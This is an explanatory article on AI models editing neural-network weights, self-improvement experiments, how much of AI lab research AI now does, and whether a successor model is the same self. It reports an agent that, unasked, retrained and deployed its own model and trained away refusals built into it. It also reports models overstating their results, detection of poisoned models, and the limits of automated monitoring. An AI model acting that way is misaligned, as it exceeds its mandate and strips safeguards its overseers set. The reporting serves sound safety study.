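The reports showed that the model often failed to finish its answers. It reasons in writing before it answers, and an answer counted as wrong if the reasoning exceeded a token limit. In one session with a 4,096-token limit, 80.5% of answers exceeded the limit, but 96% of the finished answers were correct. On one problem with a 16,384-token limit, the model repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered.

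In the session with the shorter limit, the model compared the inside of the network on 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't. The average difference gave it a direction *u*, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. In two matrices of an early layer, it replaced the weights *W* with

$$W' = W - 0.05\,u u^{\mathsf T} W$$

Since $u^{\mathsf T}u = 1$, it follows that $u^{\mathsf T}W' = 0.95\,u^{\mathsf T}W$. The matrices' output along *u* is therefore 5% smaller, and their output in every direction perpendicular to *u* is unchanged. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The researchers had supplied a function for this operation, but the model chose the direction, the layer and the strength.

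### Eight sessions from the same starting point

Fan and colleagues then added a check. Once the model had settled on an edit, the system tested it on practice problems the model couldn't see, and the model decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. In the first eight sessions of this kind, it submitted three edits:

| Session | Edit | Change on the check | Change on the 490 new problems |
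|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 2 | Changed one direction in the last layer | +6.6 points | +4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 points | +6.6 points |

The edit from session 8 raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. The gain from session 1 is small enough to be chance.

Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions. This is true of the model in use, because each submitted edit replaced the previous one. But every session began from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. Three unrelated edits would come in rising order by chance one time in six. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3%. The check would not have prevented this, because it compares each edit with the original model, not with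 the best one so far. It also gave sessions 1 and 8 the same score, although session 1's edit barely helped and session 8's was the best.

Smaller models from the same family failed. The version with 2 billion parameters made no edit. The 4-billion version broke itself in every test and withdrew its edits at the end. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4-billion and 9-billion versions both added random noise to their weights and carried on after the tests showed harm. Each size completed only one session on its own weights, so this is weak evidence that the ability comes with scale.

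### Stopping a model from repeating itself

The best edit helped at least partly by getting the model to finish more of its answers, which requires no new mathematical ability. The same was true of an earlier, better-known case, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT described it in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on November 2, 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* points out that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

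Astra changed 131,072 of the small model's weights, or 0.016% of the total. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that this raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1% after the edit, according to a Russian report, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026). Astra could not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely got stuck in loops.

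The gain also depends on the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Pyke in which the gain shrank sharply under other settings. Changing a setting may therefore prevent some of the loops without any edit.

Other tests suggest that models have limited skill at editing weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave models 42 tasks that involved reading, writing or repairing networks. The models could write small control programs as weights, but they could not yet reliably repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), Claude Code added a missing ability to a small model, but the new parts worked only on inputs that triggered them and did not improve the model in general.

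In all of these cases except the one by Fan and colleagues, one model wrote the edit and a different model received it. GPT-6 Astra's own weights and harness stayed the same, so its task was much like writing code for a user, except that the code changed another model's weights.

### When the edited model makes the next edit

Improvement can build on itself only if the edited model makes the next edit. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3.5-0.8B, the same small model that Astra had edited. The model received a list of its weight matrices and other parameters, picked one or two, read some of their values and proposed a change. A separate program tested the change on practice questions and kept it if the model answered more of them correctly. The edited model then proposed the next change.

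In the best runs, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 11.8% to 62.2%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.0% to 32.2%. One successful model differed from the original in only 16 numbers.

The model showed little sign of understanding what it had done. When the list followed the order of the layers, 62% of valid edits fell in the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the list was in random order. The model's explanation for one edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from a practice answer.

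Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. The model's proposals were no better than random ones on GSM8K, where the model reached 31.9% and the best random result under the same conditions was 32.8%. They were somewhat better on MATH-500, where the model reached 17.3% and random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts.

In a comparison relevant to recursive self-improvement, the original model proposed all the edits in some runs, and only the copy that solved the problems changed. These runs did about as well on average as those in which the edited models proposed the edits, so the edited models were no better at editing than the original. Typical runs also stalled after the first few rounds, though the luckiest kept improving.

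The separate program may explain why Ling and colleagues' model, with 0.8 billion parameters, succeeded where Fan and colleagues' larger models broke themselves. The larger models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, ran tests but didn't act on the results. Ling and colleagues had the program act on the results instead, and a few lucky edits were then enough. Their model was also unusually easy to improve, because it failed to finish about 90% of its answers.

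SEAL, the MIT system from June 2025 in which a model writes its own training data, works less directly. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes a test in which a model read a passage and later answered questions without it. The model got about 33% right with no preparation, and ordinary training on the passage barely helped. With SEAL, the model writes notes on what follows from the passage, and a training program adjusts the weights to fit them. The program then rewards the model for notes that led to better answers, so the model learns to write better notes.

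| | What the model writes | Whose weights change | Does the changed model make the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT post | New weights | Another model's | No |
| Fan and colleagues | New weights | A copy of its own | No |
| SEAL | Training data and settings | Its own | Yes |
| Ling and colleagues | New weights | Its own | Yes |

The 27-billion-parameter model diagnosed its own failure but never worked with the improved weights. The small model did work with its own improved weights, but much of its success came from luck and from the program that tested its edits. No experiment has yet combined careful diagnosis with a long series of edits that build on one another.

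### An agent that replaced its own model

An agent can also change its weights while doing a job for someone else. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports a test by Irregular, a company that studies AI security. A coding agent maintained an application that translated requests into an invented query language, and both ran on the same Qwen model.

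Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the application handled their queries. The agent could have changed the application's code, but it instead trained the model on new examples, which nobody had asked it to do. It then deployed the new version, which also replaced the model the agent itself was running on.

In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional companies. Irregular then told the agent that the application refused too many questions. The agent wrote a short program that generated training examples containing the companies' names, then trained the model on them, which removed the refusals. The program let the agent create examples that the model would not have written directly.

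Irregular arranged for the agent and the application to share a model, and the report doesn't give the frequency of this behaviour. But the test shows that code an agent writes for a user can also be code for its own use, even when the agent isn't trying to change itself. In the notation $(f, H)$, the agent changed its own *f* by repairing someone's application.

### Which code can reach a successor

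A developer may also use a model to write code for training the next one, and some of that code has far more influence on the successor than the rest:

| Code | How it can affect the successor's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Programs that write or filter training data | The successor learns to imitate what they let through |
| Rewards and graders | Training strengthens whatever earns points |
| Evaluations | They affect which version developers choose and which faults they notice |
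| The training program | An error can change what the successor learns or how well it learns |
| Tools for running experiments | They mostly save time, but a wrong result can lead researchers to a worse method |
| Product code, such as apps and billing | Usually it has no effect, unless the developer later trains on records from the product |

A small oversight in a grader can become a strong habit in the model trained with it. Suppose a model writes the grader for folder-cleaning tasks in its successor's training, and the grader awards a point if no remaining file name ends in "(1)". A careless method that deletes every such file always earns the point, while a careful method that keeps the file in the 5% of folders where it is the only copy earns the point 95% of the time.

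Suppose that at first the successor uses each method in half of its attempts. In each round, the developer keeps the attempts that earned a point and trains the successor to imitate them exactly. After *n* rounds, the share of careless attempts is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.95^{\,n}}$$

This is 63% after 10 rounds and 93% after 50. Real training is messier but would push in the same direction. Deleting the grader afterwards wouldn't help, because the habit is now in the successor's weights. A grader that also checked for lost files would have favoured the careful method.

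A bad habit in a model's weights is much harder to find than a bad rule in a skill file, which people can open and read. Goworek and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra could detect tampering in small language models by reading their weights. In all 10 runs, it picked out a model that had been poisoned during training, and in 7 of 10 it picked out one poisoned by extra training afterwards. It never found the input that triggered the bad behaviour or described the behaviour itself. A direct edit like the ones by Fan and colleagues is easier to review because it is a short program that people can read and reverse.

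### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much its model contributes to AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a later securities filing that puts Claude's share of code contributions at over 90%. "Merged code" and "contributions" may not mean quite the same thing, so Claude's share didn't necessarily rise by ten points.

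These percentages cover the whole codebase, including code that will never affect a successor. A 200-line grader makes up only 0.2% of a 100,000-line codebase, but it could influence the next model more than all the other code. Claude's share would be 99.8% if people wrote the grader and Claude wrote the rest, and 0.2% if the roles were reversed.

The company's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is more relevant to the question. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was at AL5 and more than 90%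 was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

Anthropic based this estimate on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other work records. A model from the same family may share the habits of the model it is rating and accept confident messages about finished work as accurate. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to come from small rating errors, provided the method stayed the same, but the exact level is much less certain.

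The scale of the work also limits how closely people can supervise it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Mint reports that another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that people receive about 50 of them. A monitor that looks for dangerous actions may easily miss an ordinary mistake in a grader, because writing a grader is what the agent is supposed to do.

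Anthropic also has reasons to emphasise how capable Claude is. Fortune (2026) noted that the company published its June account while preparing to sell shares and calling for an industrywide pause. A high figure supports both efforts. The securities filing is probably more reliable than a blog post, since a company can face legal action for misleading investors. But outsiders can't recalculate any of these numbers, and even accurate ones wouldn't show how fast research would have gone without AI.

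### Whether the research goes faster

Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that daily merged code per engineer at Anthropic was typically eight times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024, but the company admits that this figure almost certainly exaggerates how much more productive its engineers have become.

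Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The coding now takes 5 days and everything else still takes 60, so the project is only about 1.5 times faster. Even if the code took no time at all, the project would be less than 1.7 times faster. This fits Anthropic's assessment in August 2026, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises as saying that research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

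Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal measure of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

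Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to disagree a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely, for any AI that helps to build its successors. The two statements are compatible if AI had become useful without yet changing the long-term trend, or if the situation had changed between the two. Google hasn't published a comparison that would settle the question, such as one of similar projects with and without AI.

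Outside tests measure less of the work, but the results don't come from the companies that sell the models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so we can't tell from their results whether they would have invented it.

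The models' write-ups in this test also overstated their results. A developer who relied on such reports to choose a training method could build a worse successor while believing it was better.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other researchers had studied but not yet published work on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome suggests that agents can have more trouble producing sound research than writing the code for it.

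Agents do much better when someone has already defined the problem and a way to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

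This is direct evidence that AI systems can improve another model's behaviour. However, the agents worked on other small models, not their own successors, and people had chosen the faults. The agents would have no target to work towards if nobody had measured the fault. The folder-cleaning grader has this weakness, because its score rises as the behaviour gets worse.

Agents are also quickly getting better at training other models. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) covers PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can improve a language model through further training. Scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of choosing what to do next. Claude matched a human researcher's judgement at difficult points in real projects 51% of the time in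 November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The results of Epoch AI's test may therefore be a poor guide to what agents will be able to do in a year.

### Whether a successor is the same self

If Claude writes the code that trains the next Claude, one could say either that it changed itself or that it helped make something else.

The case for "something else" is that the first model keeps running with the same weights, and deleting the successor would not affect it. Even in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the model that did the editing never changed. In another part of that study, they overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of the model with noise, so that the copy solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and repaired the copy well enough to solve 33% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. This is closer to a doctor treating an identical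 twin than to a sick doctor treating themself, which is the comparison Fan and colleagues make, because the model that made the repair was never damaged.

Salib's argument that an AI would fear a successor with different goals also depends on the two being separate. In Hao and Ho's study, models almost never identified with another deployment that had the same weights, so they would presumably be even less likely to identify with a model that had different weights.

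One argument that an agent changes itself when it replaces its model is that every change to oneself affects only a later self. A student who decides to learn French can't speak it yet, and an agent that saves a skill finishes the current step with its old harness. If changing the harness, from $(f, H_{t-1})$ to $(f, H_t)$, counts as self-modification, it seems arbitrary to exclude changing the model, from $(f, H)$ to $(f', H)$.

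This argument is strongest when the old agent stops and a new one takes over its work. In Irregular's test, however, the same agent kept its job and files and continued on a model it had trained. An owner who has used an assistant for a year may also see it as the same assistant after an upgrade, if it behaves differently but keeps its memories and skills. Chalmers' view that people talk to an entity tied to a thread of memory could support the owner's view, if the thread continues on the new model.

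The student comparison fails when the old and new models both keep running. There is only one student afterwards, but a developer can offer both models for months, and they may give different answers to the same question. It is hard to see how both could be the same self in any ordinary sense. The size of the change also matters, because a copy with 16 altered numbers is more plausibly the same model than one trained from scratch.

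It makes sense to call the change self-modification if the new model replaces the old one inside a continuing agent, and building a successor if it doesn't. Most of the AI-written code at laboratories that affects a model belongs in the second group.

The risk of passing on a bad habit doesn't depend on which description is right. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that under full recursive self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment could become "more frequent but less understood" over time. Suppose a bad habit appears in a share $m_0$ of a model's actions, and each successor shows it *r* times as often as the model before. After *n* generations the share is

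$$m_n = m_0\, r^{\,n}$$

as long as it remains small. Starting from 0.1%, ten generations with $r = 1.5$ bring it to 5.8%, while ten with $r = 0.5$ bring it to about one in a million. A careless grader pushes *r* up, and good evaluations and the kind of repair work that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested push it down. Neither the companies' figures nor the outside research tests measure *r*.
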